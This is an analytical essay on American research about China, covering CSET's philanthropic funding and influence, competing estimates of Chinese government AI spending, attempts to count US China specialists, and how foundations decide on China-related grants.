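In 2019 Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed $55 million over five years to start CSET at Georgetown University. Toner joined at the founding. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she recalls that when the founders described a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security, listeners asked whether they meant four people. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, believes that CSET exists only because funders trusted its first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Schneider had spent years trying to interest people in competition with China and remembers that they found the idea "too spicy". His account is one person's recollection, but no other funder has since repeated the investment.

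By 2022 CSET had more than 30 analysts and a nine-person data team, and it had translated over 100 Chinese policy documents. That was large for a think tank but modest by historical standards. In the 1950s and 1960s the Ford Foundation spent roughly $16 million a year, in today's prices, on China studies. CSET had $11 million a year and spent only part of it on China research, because it also studied subjects such as American immigration rules and the Pentagon's use of AI.

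The length of the commitment mattered as much as its size. American think tanks usually pay for policy research with single-project grants of $100,000 to $200,000, often lasting a year. Each grant covers about one analyst, who has to promise a result in advance and start looking for the next grant before finishing. No single project can justify a permanent data team, a large commercial database or a stock of translations for other people to use. Some of CSET's reports appear to have cost more than $750,000 each. Its analysts also had time to answer questions from officials and congressional staff, which project grants rarely cover.

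Secure funding let CSET hire people before they were experts. Saif Khan, a lawyer with a physics degree, became a leading specialist on American semiconductor policy within about two years. Remco Zwetsloot, whose doctorate in political science was on a loosely related subject, became a leading specialist on skilled immigration about as quickly. Neither had the record in his field to win a project grant easily. But CSET is a single case, and the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of choosing able people.

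### Estimating what China spent on AI

On 26 July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the Air Force's intelligence chief, told an audience that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Oriana Pawlyk reported the speech for Military.com in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Jamieson published no method and did not say whether the money was public or private. Defense Daily quoted her as saying, "Go compare what we are spending to what China is spending." A year later, Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman compared the $70 billion in The Hill with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research.

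Government spending of $70 billion on AI research would have exceeded the roughly $63 billion that China's finance ministry reported for public research and development in all fields in 2018. The ministry does not publish a figure for AI, so Acharya and Arnold (2019), in the CSET paper *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, multiplied its total for each kind of research by the share they estimated went to AI.

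For basic research, they looked at grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. Grants that matched a keyword search for AI terms made up 3.1 percent of the money. Under the foundation's own categories, AI alone received 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

For applied research, Acharya and Arnold went through funding calls from a group of state programmes, which described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or an AI method. A looser test that also counted robots and anything "smart" raised the number to 85. Weighted by money, AI's share was between 3 and 13 percent, depending on the test. Acharya and Arnold lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because much of the robotics money would have gone on hardware.

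The estimate of spending on military AI research was mostly guesswork. It was based on all the science spending that China's finance ministry had left unexplained, and on the assumptions that this spending was military, that 60 percent of it paid for research, and that 1 to 10 percent of the research money went to AI.

| Type of research | Total, 2018 | Share for AI | AI spending | Stated certainty |
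|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

The military row has no true minimum, because even its low figure includes all the unexplained money, and Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all of that money was military.

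They had low to moderate confidence that China's government had spent a few billion dollars, but moderate to high confidence that it had not spent tens of billions. They could be more confident in the second judgement because it would hold even if their estimate were much further off. Tripling the top of the range gives about $25 billion, little more than a third of the figure in circulation. The US government planned to spend roughly $5 billion on civilian and military research in 2020, so the two governments appeared to be spending amounts of the same order of magnitude.

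Jamieson's starting figure of $12 billion is believable because it covered all spending on AI systems. Acharya and Arnold thought that state-backed venture capital might have put another $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, and Chinese companies' own spending would be on top of that. But Jamieson's forecast of nearly sixfold growth in three years had no published support, and commentators made the problem worse by treating it as a government research budget.

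Two months after the CSET paper, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs federally funded research centres, published *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study of much the same programmes. They used the American government's budget definition of AI, which excludes most robotics. They classed 0.7 percent of the applied programmes' money as AI, against CSET's 3 to 13 percent, and identified $138 million in all. They declined to scale this up to a national total because the two programmes with usable data make up about a tenth of China's civilian research spending. If one applies their percentages to CSET's totals anyway, civilian AI research comes to about $0.5 billion, less than a third of CSET's low figure. Their work strengthens the case that $70 billion was far too high, but it also suggests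 that nobody outside China knew the real number.

Colvin and colleagues also describe how such mistakes arise. Commentators who believed in a single Chinese plan compared a $15 billion AI fund announced by Tianjin's government with what the US government spends on AI research. But the fund was local, had no annual budget, did not focus on research, and had not yet been spent.

The press took up CSET's finding quickly. MIT Technology Review wrote that the new numbers "directly oppose the prevailing narrative", though it later corrected its article to be less certain about China's military spending. There is much less evidence that officials changed what they said, and no public correction from the Air Force is known. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Nand Mulchandani, acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had rejected claims that China led in military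 AI. But Mulchandani was talking about capability, and the centre had its own China analysts. Allen (2023), in *Gregory Allen Testimony*, says he spent three years there and that his duties included advising senior officials on China's AI sector.

The broader claim that China was outspending the United States persisted. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to the South China Morning Post, even CSET concluded in 2021 that China's military might be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more. Its researchers had studied Chinese military contracts and estimated the spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year.

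### From CSET to the White House and RAND

Within about two years of CSET's founding, some of its staff were working in the White House. Matheny took a senior technology post in the Biden administration in 2021 and left the following year to run RAND, which does several hundred million dollars of research a year. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also went from CSET to the White House. WIRED traced key work on the 2022 chip export controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including these three.

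This is a lot of influence for a centre with about 30 analysts, but part of it came from people who held office and might have done so without CSET. Matheny had run a government agency before CSET existed, which is one reason funders trusted him.

CSET's record is also weaker evidence for the value of China expertise than it appears. Matheny was not a China specialist, and neither Khan nor Zwetsloot came to CSET as one. Toner describes China specialists as "woven throughout" the staff, helping with both language and particular subjects. The careers of CSET's alumni therefore show how far technology analysts can go when they work beside people who read Chinese, but they are less useful for judging the prospects of someone whose main skill is reading party documents.

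CSET's papers also had some influence, according to Toner, its director. Officials liked them because they could forward a public link, whereas classified reports are hard to share. One agency told CSET that its explainer on terms such as "generative AI" had directly influenced the wording of a policy document. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in China, CSET staff asked what data officials would need to enforce them. All these examples come from Toner, and nobody has independently measured how often CSET's work changed a decision.

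### One funder and the idea of a race

An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, makes the main case against this network. It argues that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race with China towards artificial general intelligence. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, which are both in the group, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

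The danger is that a congressional staff member might read a CSET paper, check it against a RAND report, ask a Horizon fellow for advice, and believe that three independent sources agreed, when all three shared a funder. They might all be right, and shared funding does not mean that anyone dictated their views. But a grantmaker worried about catastrophic risks from AI will tend to choose people who share that worry, and they will tend to study the questions it raises.

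It is hard to blame CSET for starting the talk of a race, because the Transformer article dates American fears to 2017, two years before CSET opened. That year, by its account, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators about Chinese competitors while facing questions about privacy. Technology companies had far more money than CSET and a direct interest in lighter regulation or defence contracts. CSET's best-known early finding on China's budget also gave reason for less alarm.

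The charge is stronger for what the government did in response to the fear. CSET wrote about export controls on semiconductors in 2020, and some of its former staff then helped put such controls in place. An official who already saw China as a rival could learn from CSET which tools might work. So the dispute is partly about whether better information on how to compete makes a government more likely to compete.

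The article includes no response from Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan or CSET. Toner's interview is the closest thing to one, but it predates the article and does not address the funding. She says that when she entered the field, around 2017, people in AI kept giving her technical reasons why there was no race with China. In her view, they missed the point because the national security establishment had already turned towards competition with China, and AI was only one part of that competition. She also says that most of her colleagues are not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that human-level AI is close). She was describing the staff in 2025, and those who had already left for the White House may have thought differently.

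Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. It supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's author works, and a Tarbell fellowship paid for a reporter at ChinaTalk, where Schneider interviewed Toner. The funder has evidently not suppressed criticism of its grantees, but the field is so small that even the debate about its influence is largely among people it pays.

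### CSET since 2025

Toner became CSET's interim executive director in 2025, following Matheny and Dewey Murdick. She plans to keep CSET's original mix of data, translation and technical knowledge, and wants to do more work on the most advanced AI systems. In a recent study, CSET analysed 2,800 AI contracts awarded by the Chinese military. The largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most went to private firms and universities without a traditional role in defence.

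Other organisations now imitate CSET. Toner cites RAND's large programme on emerging technology and the translations and data graphics from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as proof that the model works. RAND is weaker evidence, though, because CSET's founding director has been running RAND.

AI is also making parts of CSET's work cheaper. Schneider says he can now code charts in two hours that he used to think would need a team and budget like CSET's. Toner replies that a larger team can still do things one person can't, such as testing several models against each other and checking their output. Her data team has used language models to work out when different names in a large collection of text refer to the same company, a problem that had long made such data hard to use. People still have to decide which Chinese documents are worth collecting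 and whether the model's interpretation of them is correct.

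## Counting the researchers, 2021 to 2026

The United States has no official register of people who study China. The available numbers come from a careers charity, a podcaster who knows much of the field personally, and academics who compiled a mailing list for a survey. Each source counted a different group of people and used its own criteria.

The lowest figure comes from 80,000 Hours. It guessed that in 2021 fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10 percent of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. Those guesses imply a total below 100, but 80,000 Hours then writes that "only around 100 people" do this work, treating the upper limit as an estimate.

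The 10 percent comes from an October 2021 count of 60 staff, affiliates and fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Three of them, or 5 percent, worked on China-related topics, so 80,000 Hours set its estimate higher to allow a margin. But the sample is so small that, even if it were a random sample of the profession, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. It was not random, and it left out CSET, although 80,000 Hours names CSET among the think tanks that analyse Chinese AI.

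80,000 Hours has since added events from 2025 and a list of Chinese institutions as of 2026, but its headcount still dates from 2021. The headcount is also a poor measure of American expertise, because it would include a British researcher in Oxford who arranges meetings with Chinese scientists but not an American who studies Chinese chip subsidies for the Pentagon.

### Rebuilding the 2022 estimate

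In 2022, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk and the podcaster Pradyumna Prasad made the broadest attempt to count these researchers. They estimated that about 700 people in the United States researched the People's Republic of China for a living outside the federal government. Schneider had recorded interviews with more than 250 journalists, academics and policymakers and had spent six years in think tanks, but he and Prasad did not compile a list of names. They warned that some of their numbers could be wrong by a factor of two.

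The parts do not add up to 700. Schneider and Prasad surveyed the field twice, once briefly and once in more detail, and got different results.

| Group | Brief version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Senior fellows at leading think tanks | 24 (all fellows) | 15 |
| Research assistants there with at least passable Mandarin | Not given | 24 |
| Federally funded research centres | Not given | 50 |
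| Military colleges | 24 | 100 |
| Academics whose work touches on policy | 250 | 250 |
| Private sector | "A few dozen" | 100 |
| Total | About 335 | About 540 |

The brief total counts "a few dozen" as 36. The two versions differ by a factor of four on military colleges alone. Schneider and Prasad also gave their total as 700 and then immediately as 600. Elsewhere they used 700 for academics outside China whose research reaches Washington, which would make it a worldwide figure for one profession. They then multiplied that 700 by an average salary of $100,000 to estimate that the world spends $70 million a year on such research, so the inconsistency in the 700 figure also affects their spending estimate.

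The count of researchers outside the government should exclude the 100 at military colleges such as the National Defense University, because these colleges belong to the Defense Department. That lowers the total to about 440. The private-sector group works mainly for companies with interests in China and publishes little. Excluding it as well leaves about 340 people whose work could inform public debate.

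An error of up to a factor of two would put the detailed total between 270 and 1,080. Errors in the six numbers may not cancel out, because they all came from the same two people. If Schneider knew Washington think tanks better than universities in the Midwest, for example, every academic figure would be too low.

### Checking the number of academics

The 540 include 250 academics, and this is the least certain part of the count. Schneider and Prasad started from a programme that trains China scholars to make their work more useful to policymakers, run by the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that organises exchanges. The programme had taken about 20 academics every two years for 15 years, or roughly 150 people. They did not explain how they got from 150 to 250. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *What Does it Take to Explain China to America?* (2025) seems to describe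 the same programme and gives the number trained as 160.

Greitens and Truex had already compiled a much better list for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), which surveyed social scientists about how the Chinese government had interfered with their research. They combined members of the Association for Asian Studies, people who had spoken about China at recent academic conferences, people who had published in *The China Quarterly* in the previous decade, researchers with doctorates at major think tanks, and a crowdsourced list of female experts. After removing duplicates and people who did not belong, they had 1,967 names in 2018, of whom 1,313 were in the United States.

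That is more than five times Schneider and Prasad's figure. Historians made up 36 percent of the whole list, and some of them presumably study periods long before the People's Republic. If the share was the same in the United States, excluding all historians would still leave about 840 people, including around 410 political scientists.

A scholar could get onto the mailing list with a single article or conference talk, which is a looser test than being paid mainly to study China. But even if half the names were wrong, more than 650 academics would remain, and Greitens and Truex think they missed some early-career researchers. So 700 is almost certainly too low for everyone who studies any aspect of the People's Republic for a living. It is a more reasonable number for people whose research bears on policy, but the list can't be used to check this because it doesn't record who writes about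 policy.

*American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021) describes a National Committee survey that offers a second check. In December 2020, the committee sent questions to 125 American organisations with a "critical mass" of specialists or activities, leaving out any with only one or two researchers on the relevant topics. If each of the 125 had at least three researchers, they employed at least 375 people. The true number could be lower, since some people hold posts at two organisations and a few organisations may have qualified by running exchanges or events. But 375 is of the same order as the 2022 estimate, and the committee asked specialists in each field which organisations it had missed.

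There are probably several hundred people outside the government who do research on China that bears on policy, and at least several hundred other academics who study the country for different reasons.

### Five people on semiconductors

Schneider and Prasad also estimated how many people worked on particular subjects, though they gave no figure for AI. They thought perhaps five focused on Chinese semiconductor policy, five on space, three on biotechnology and a dozen on how the Communist Party's leaders make decisions. None of the biotechnology researchers approached the subject as a source of catastrophic risk. About 20 people studied the Chinese military, with maybe five working specifically on nuclear policy. One person spent half their time on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

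These numbers may cover the whole field or only the 250 academics Schneider and Prasad had just discussed. If they cover the whole field, the figure of 20 people studying the Chinese military is hard to believe, because the same estimate puts 150 China researchers at military colleges and federally funded centres, and many of them presumably study China's armed forces. In the National Committee's survey, 36 of the 82 organisations that replied said they worked on China's military. If the numbers cover only academics, the count of five semiconductor researchers leaves out think tank analysts, including those at CSET who had been writing about chip controls since 2020.

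Berris and colleagues quote one reviewer of the survey as saying that think tanks had few "PLA watchers" who used Chinese sources, but perhaps many "PLA commentators". (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.) This may explain the gap, since someone who counts only the watchers could easily arrive at 20. Another reviewer complained that "everyone is a China expert these days", and one respondent noted that many experts from other fields now influenced China policy, but that not all of them had studied the country.

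A counting error would matter less for the small numbers than for the total. Even if the true semiconductor figure were twice the count, there would be only ten people, and the departure of two or three would be a serious loss.

Of the 82 organisations that replied to the National Committee's survey, three had a programme or centre whose name referred to technology: CSET, DigiChina, and a Council on Foreign Relations programme on emerging technologies and digital policy. This is a rough measure of the work being done on AI, and an underestimate, because a general China programme can employ someone who studies AI. But respondents listed AI among the major gaps in research. Berris and colleagues noted that experts on advanced technology had emerged since the committee's previous survey about ten years earlier.

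### Twenty-five openings a year

Schneider estimated that people under 26 could compete for only about 25 full-time openings a year at think tanks and similar employers, such as the advisory firms Eurasia Group and Albright Stonebridge. More than a hundred students had asked Schneider for career advice, but the estimate is not based on a count of job advertisements.

This fits the rest of the estimate. If the leading think tanks have 24 research assistants who each stay one or two years, those think tanks need to fill 12 to 24 posts a year. Advisory firms and smaller think tanks could easily account for the remaining posts.

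The same arithmetic suggests that a senior post at a leading think tank is harder to get than a first job there. If the 15 senior fellows each stay for 15 years, one post opens each year on average. Hardly any of the year's 25 recruits can expect to get one, so most will need to move to the government, a university or a business if they want to keep working on China. The estimate excludes openings at those employers, so 25 is not the number of people who enter the field each year.

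### Is the comparison with economics fair?

To show how small the field is, Schneider and Prasad compared it with economic research that informs the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve employs more than 400 economists with doctorates. The American Economic Association has 23,000 members, about half of them apparently working academics. Schneider and Prasad assumed that half of those academics do significant work in relevant fields, which gives nearly 6,000. That is eight to eleven times the number of China researchers, depending on whether the China total is 700 or 540.

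The comparison defines economists more broadly than China researchers. The Federal Reserve's list of relevant research includes labour markets, industrial organisation and behavioural economics, so an economist who studies supermarket pricing might qualify. Schneider and Prasad acknowledged the problem and suggested that adding scholars of international relations and historians of American and East Asian foreign policy might raise the China total to 1,200, or about one China researcher for every five economists. Using Greitens and Truex's 1,313 names gives a similar ratio.

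A bigger problem with the comparison to the Federal Reserve's 400 economists is that they work inside the institution that makes the decisions. Their closest equivalents are the China analysts at the CIA and other agencies, whom the estimate excludes. Those agencies may employ more than 400 China analysts, but outsiders don't know the number.

Economists probably outnumber China researchers several times over, but the ratio is weak evidence of whether there are enough of either. Interest rates affect every American household, and there would be thousands of academic economists even without the Federal Reserve. Comparing the number of China researchers with the number of Soviet specialists in, say, 1970 would be more useful, and Schneider and Prasad wanted someone to make that kind of comparison.

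### Has the field grown?

In 2022 Schneider and Prasad wrote that the flow of researchers into the field had not increased, even as relations with China worsened. But in the National Committee's survey, 39 of the 82 organisations said their staff or affiliates had increased over the previous three to five years, 12 of them significantly. Staffing had stayed the same at 32 and fallen at 11.

Both accounts could be right. A think tank's China staff can grow when it gives titles to retired officials or moves a defence specialist onto China, but neither creates a job for a new graduate who reads Chinese. One organisation in the survey reported that its national security staff were working more on China simply because American strategy had shifted. Several others said that demand for research on China had risen but that they couldn't afford to hire. Organisations that were shrinking may also have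 been less likely to reply.

At the end of 2025, Schneider wrote in ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) that there were "still only a handful of analysts" working publicly in English on technology and China. Taken literally, this is too low, since ChinaTalk had recently taken on four analysts, whom Schneider names in the same article, and CSET, DigiChina and Ding's newsletter were all publishing. The phrase more plausibly describes people who write about Chinese technology every week for a general audience. Schneider was also asking readers for money to hire more staff, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

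The remark suggests that the supply of researchers has not caught up with interest. ChinaTalk had 65,000 newsletter subscribers by then, 60 percent more than a year earlier. The remark can't show whether the field has shrunk since 2022, because the earlier estimate covered research on every aspect of China.

Other recent work looks at specialists' opinions or at students rather than counting specialists. For *Surveying the Experts*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) asked American specialists at the end of 2025 how they expected relations with China to develop. In March 2026 USCET warned that within a decade there would be a "critical shortage" of people with deep experience in China, because today's specialists will retire and too few students are going to China to replace them.

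That forecast depends on how old the specialists are. Of the 562 scholars who answered Greitens and Truex's survey in 2018, 30 percent were full professors and 22 percent were assistant professors, the usual first rank on the way to a permanent post, so universities had evidently been hiring until then. Most of those assistant professors should still be working in 2036, so a shortage within ten years would probably appear first among people in their twenties and thirties. But about a third of the respondents worked outside the United States, and the survey came before the pandemic closed China to most foreign students.

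### Inside the intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies keep their number of China analysts secret. Historians know the CIA had 38 Soviet and East European analysts in 1948 because the agency later released its records, but no comparable records are public for China analysts today.

Even a leaked staffing figure would be hard to interpret, because an agency could double its China staff and add very little expertise. A former CIA analyst told Schneider that the agencies' worst problem was having too many people working on China who were not China experts, because demand for analysis had grown faster than the agencies could hire and train.

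The secrecy matters more for some subjects than for others. Another analyst, who had worked on China at the CIA for many years, read the 2022 estimate and thought that outsiders understood the broadest questions, such as what Xi Jinping ultimately wants, about as well as the agencies did. But the analyst thought the agencies knew far more about what Chinese forces can do and how well they do it. Counts of outside researchers therefore probably understate American knowledge of China's military more than American knowledge of its politics.

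### What a proper count would need

The best starting point for a count of think tank staff is a list that Michael Cerny and Rory Truex compiled for *Under Pressure* (2024), a study of whether people in Washington feel pressure to sound tough on China. They took American think tanks from two directories and copied the names of all staff and associates from the think tanks' websites. The resulting list had 7,841 people with working email addresses at 102 organisations in 2023.

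The survey can't serve as a headcount, because only 495 people, or 6.3 percent of the list, completed it. Of those, 134 said they had expertise in East Asia. If the same share applied to the whole list, it would include about 2,100 such experts. But people who know the region were probably more willing to answer questions about China, and if all the East Asia experts on the list responded, there are only 134. The category also includes specialists on Japan and Korea. Counting the China researchers on the list would require looking people up one by one.

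A count of researchers would also need a rule for people with more than one job. Brookings lists Jamie Horsley and Susan Thornton as nonresident senior fellows of its China centre, but both are also senior fellows at Yale Law School's China centre, so adding up staff pages would count them twice. The simplest rule is to count each person once, at the employer that pays most of their salary, and only if most of that job is about China. Administrators and event staff would not count.

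Two lists compiled separately would help to show how many people both missed. Suppose one list had 400 names and the other had 300, with 200 people on both. The first list would include two thirds of the people on the second, which suggests its 400 names are about two thirds of a field of 600. The real number would probably be somewhat higher, since well-known researchers are likely to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

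To measure China expertise as well as the number of researchers, the count would have to record whether each person reads Chinese, how long they have lived in China, what subject they work on and roughly how old they are. It would also need to follow people who leave the field, because a list of current staff would miss them. Some of the 55 foreign policy professionals whom Cerny and Truex interviewed described leaving as one response to pressure over their views on China.

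## How funders decide on China research, 2022 to 2026

Very little public research on China pays for itself. Universities employ the academics, but most other researchers depend on a foundation, company or government that decides, often once a year, whether to keep funding them. Some people suspect funders give little to this work because they don't know enough about China to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

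### Who pays

Schneider and Prasad described the funders in the 2022 post where they also estimated the size of the field. They relied on Schneider's experience and a quick look through the donor lists of large think tanks, so their figures are rough.

| Source | Usual size in 2022 | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | More than $500,000 a year | Repeated from year to year |
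| Other companies | Less than $250,000 a project | A year at most |
| Norway, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan | Often $100,000 to $250,000 a grant | A year |
| Older foundations, such as Ford, Smith Richardson and MacArthur | "Small", with no figure | Short |
| Newsletter subscribers | Enough for one full-time job, at the newsletter Sinocism | No fixed term |

The steadiest corporate money comes from arms makers, which gain when American officials fear China. Foreign governments give in the hope of influencing American policy. A think tank that depends on such donors has a reason to avoid some conclusions, though this doesn't prove that its research is slanted. The one-year limit may damage expertise more than these incentives do, because learning to read Chinese Communist Party documents takes longer than a year.

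China's government used to pay for some of the Chinese teaching on American campuses through the Confucius Institutes, most of which have closed. Lin Zhang, a communication scholar at the University of New Hampshire, replied to the 2022 post that public universities like that one had relied heavily on this money, and asked who would replace it. People were still asking that in October 2026. Times Higher Education's *‘Fund China studies’ to remove need for Confucius Institutes* (2026) quotes a critic who thinks Western democracies have left Chinese teaching to organizations backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

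Much of the money foundations spend on China doesn't train Americans to understand the country. The Diplomat's *Funding Freedom in China*, a 2025 opinion article, puts the Ford Foundation's China budget at $12 million a year. The foundation's *China in the World* lists four approaches, only one of which is research and dialogue on relations with the United States. The others include work such as strengthening philanthropy inside China. The Gates Foundation pledged $50 million over five years to a drug research institute it set up with Beijing's city government and Tsinghua University.

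Open Philanthropy was the main exception. It made the founding grant to CSET and kept funding it afterward. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. That equals about eight years of Ford's entire China budget, though CSET spent only part of it on China.

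The federal government probably spends more than all of these donors together, through its own analysts and the research centres it funds, but it publishes no total. Schneider and Prasad thought the government should also pay for more public research, since everyone benefits from it. They wanted philanthropists to fund this work first, to show officials what good research looks like. They reported that congressional staff had credited CSET's papers with inspiring two legislative proposals. The government has since reduced its support for training. Levine and Doshi, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, list three federal programmes for study in China that are now suspended.

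### The claimed cycle

One argument is that funders' ignorance about China perpetuates itself. If nobody on a foundation's staff can judge proposals about China, the foundation funds few of them. Few people then gain experience in the field, so the foundation has hardly anyone to hire as an adviser or grantmaker.

No single source seems to make this whole argument. Joel Becker came closest in 2023, while deciding whether to fund ChinaTalk as a "regrantor" for Manifund, a website that gives individuals a budget of other donors' money to hand out. On the page for ChinaTalk's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, Becker wondered how the best English-language media on China could have been running on $35,000 a year. Becker suggested that one possible answer was a "vicious cycle" in which grantmakers who lack China expertise don't fund the work that would help them gain it. Becker didn't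 mention careers or hiring there, so the whole argument is an inference that combines Becker's remark with what others have written about those topics.

Becker offered the cycle as one of at least six guesses. The others were that funders disliked small media companies, didn't want to bother with such small grants or were politically nervous, and that Schneider was hurt by having no doctorate or by knowing few people in philanthropy. Some months later, when offering another $5,000, Becker attributed ChinaTalk's trouble raising money to "understandable but frustrating" political reasons and did not mention the cycle.

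The best evidence that missing expertise affects grants comes from Australia. In May 2024, 63 China specialists sent a letter of complaint to the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine. Times Higher Education's *China research crisis point Australian scholars warn* reports that the council's largest scheme had funded 421 projects the year before and that none was about China. Only one of the 318 experts in the council's pool of reviewers, David Goodman of the University of Sydney, specialised in China. Goodman, who had signed the letter, estimated that about 400 Australian academics were actively researching the country.

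Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 421 successful projects was about China. If one successful project in a hundred were normally about China, a year with none would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But scholars may have submitted fewer China proposals, and the council's critics gave no count of those it rejected. The *Letter to ARC on review of NCGP* (2024) says "there may be many reasons". It suggests that the two general panels handling these proposals risk judging them only by the debates in their own disciplines, and so missing what is new about the work on China.

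The decline had also begun long before 2023. Pearls and Irritations' *Academics say China studies sector in ‘crisis’ amid a funding shortage* cites a government-funded report that found the council's China projects had been declining for more than a decade. A shortage of reviewers could explain that decline only if the shortage had lasted as long. Goodman also had a stake in the explanation, since the China centre he directs had won no funding from the council in two years. The council didn't take up the scholars' request for a separate Asia panel and said it looked for qualified reviewers every year.

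American foundations leave more of the choice to their own staff, and there is no published count of how many of those staff read Chinese. The nearest American evidence is about schools. Kumar Garg runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which raises money from rich donors and has specialists spend it. In *Can donors save science?* (Schneider, 2025), an interview, Garg said the Walton Family Foundation had wanted to fund more educational technology but held back because it lacked technical experts. After his organisation supplied them, the foundation became "way more ambitious". Garg was describing a service his organisation sells, but this is how the first step of the cycle would work, and in this case a single intermediary was enough to fix the lack of experts.

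Funders can also ask for help with proposals about China, as many do with proposals that use AI, another subject few of them know well. Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* describes research on how grantmakers assess such proposals, in which 59 percent of programme officers relied on expertise inside their organisation and 68 percent looked for support outside it.

A funder's lack of expertise can even make it more willing to give. ChinaTalk wrote in its application that the United States had "no more than 700 China researchers", which presented a rough estimate as a maximum and omitted that the estimate excluded the government. A China specialist might have questioned the number, but Becker, who felt able to judge ChinaTalk's work on AI, accepted it from Schneider, called it "almost unbelievable", and counted it as a reason to give.

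There is no direct evidence for the second step, that funders turn down an unusual share of China proposals. Foundations announce the grants they make but rarely say what they rejected. The third step, that few grants lead to few experienced people, is better supported because many junior posts depend on grants. Chen (2026), in *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*, blames a lack of career paths, along with political friction, for the shrinking supply of specialists. ChinaTalk hired young analysts when its income grew.

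The last step, that there is nobody to hire as an adviser, is weak if taken literally. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and to which many funders of AI safety have ties. Its *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, first written in 2018, says that the movement's organisations "struggle to find people" who know both China and effective altruism. 80,000 Hours thought that ten people with at least three years of relevant study or life in China would be useful within a few years.

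But the United States had several hundred China researchers, and a foundation could have paid any of them for a day's advice. That might not have helped, because according to 80,000 Hours, organisations find it hard to use the judgement of a China expert who doesn't "speak the language of effective altruism". So these funders mainly lacked China experts they already trusted. Even so, the same 80,000 Hours page says that Open Philanthropy had recently funded several organisations working in China.

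### The cycle in numbers

It makes sense for a funder who can't tell good China proposals from harmful ones to fund none of them if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. Suppose half of all proposals would produce a benefit worth 2 units and the other half would do harm worth 3. The funder would then expect each grant to do a net harm of half a unit (half of 3 minus half of 2), even though half of the proposals are good.

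Now suppose the funder hires a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 proposals, the reviewer approves 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. The good grants add 80 units and the bad ones subtract 30, so the 50 approved grants are worth 50 units, or an average of 1.0 each.

| How often the reviewer is right | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Average value of an approved grant |
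|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25 | 25 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | +1.0 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | +2.0 |

The reviewer needs to be right only slightly more than 60 percent of the time for the grants to be worth making. The funder still has to believe that the reviewer is that accurate, and someone who can't judge proposals may not be able to judge reviewers either. Because the field is so small, the reviewer will also often know the applicant.

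The result depends heavily on the assumption that bad grants do harm. If a bad grant only wasted the money, at a cost of 1 unit, the ignorant funder would expect to gain 0.5 on every grant and should fund them all. 80,000 Hours warns that a clumsy first approach might lead the Chinese government to blacklist an organisation, which would do lasting harm. That is a serious risk for a charity working in Beijing but hardly one for a newsletter written in the United States. The worst likely outcome for the newsletter is that nobody reads it or that it spreads a false alarm.

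### Two appeals for money

In 2023, ChinaTalk asked Manifund's donors for $150,000. Of this, $85,000 was for a full-time fellow on China and AI safety, and most of the rest was to let Schneider give up corporate consulting. Until then, subscriptions and occasional advertisements had funded ChinaTalk. The donations listed on Schneider's Manifund page total $37,567, a quarter of the request. More than half of that came from a single $20,000 gift, made about a year after the first donation. Becker had hoped that Manifund would provide at least $50,000.

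Some of the difficulty came from the proposal itself, which would have confused even a funder with deep expertise on China. Becker found it unfocused and thought that Schneider was trying to guess which project would be easiest to fund. That made it hard to tell what Schneider considered most important. Applicants may learn to guess like this from years of single-project grants.

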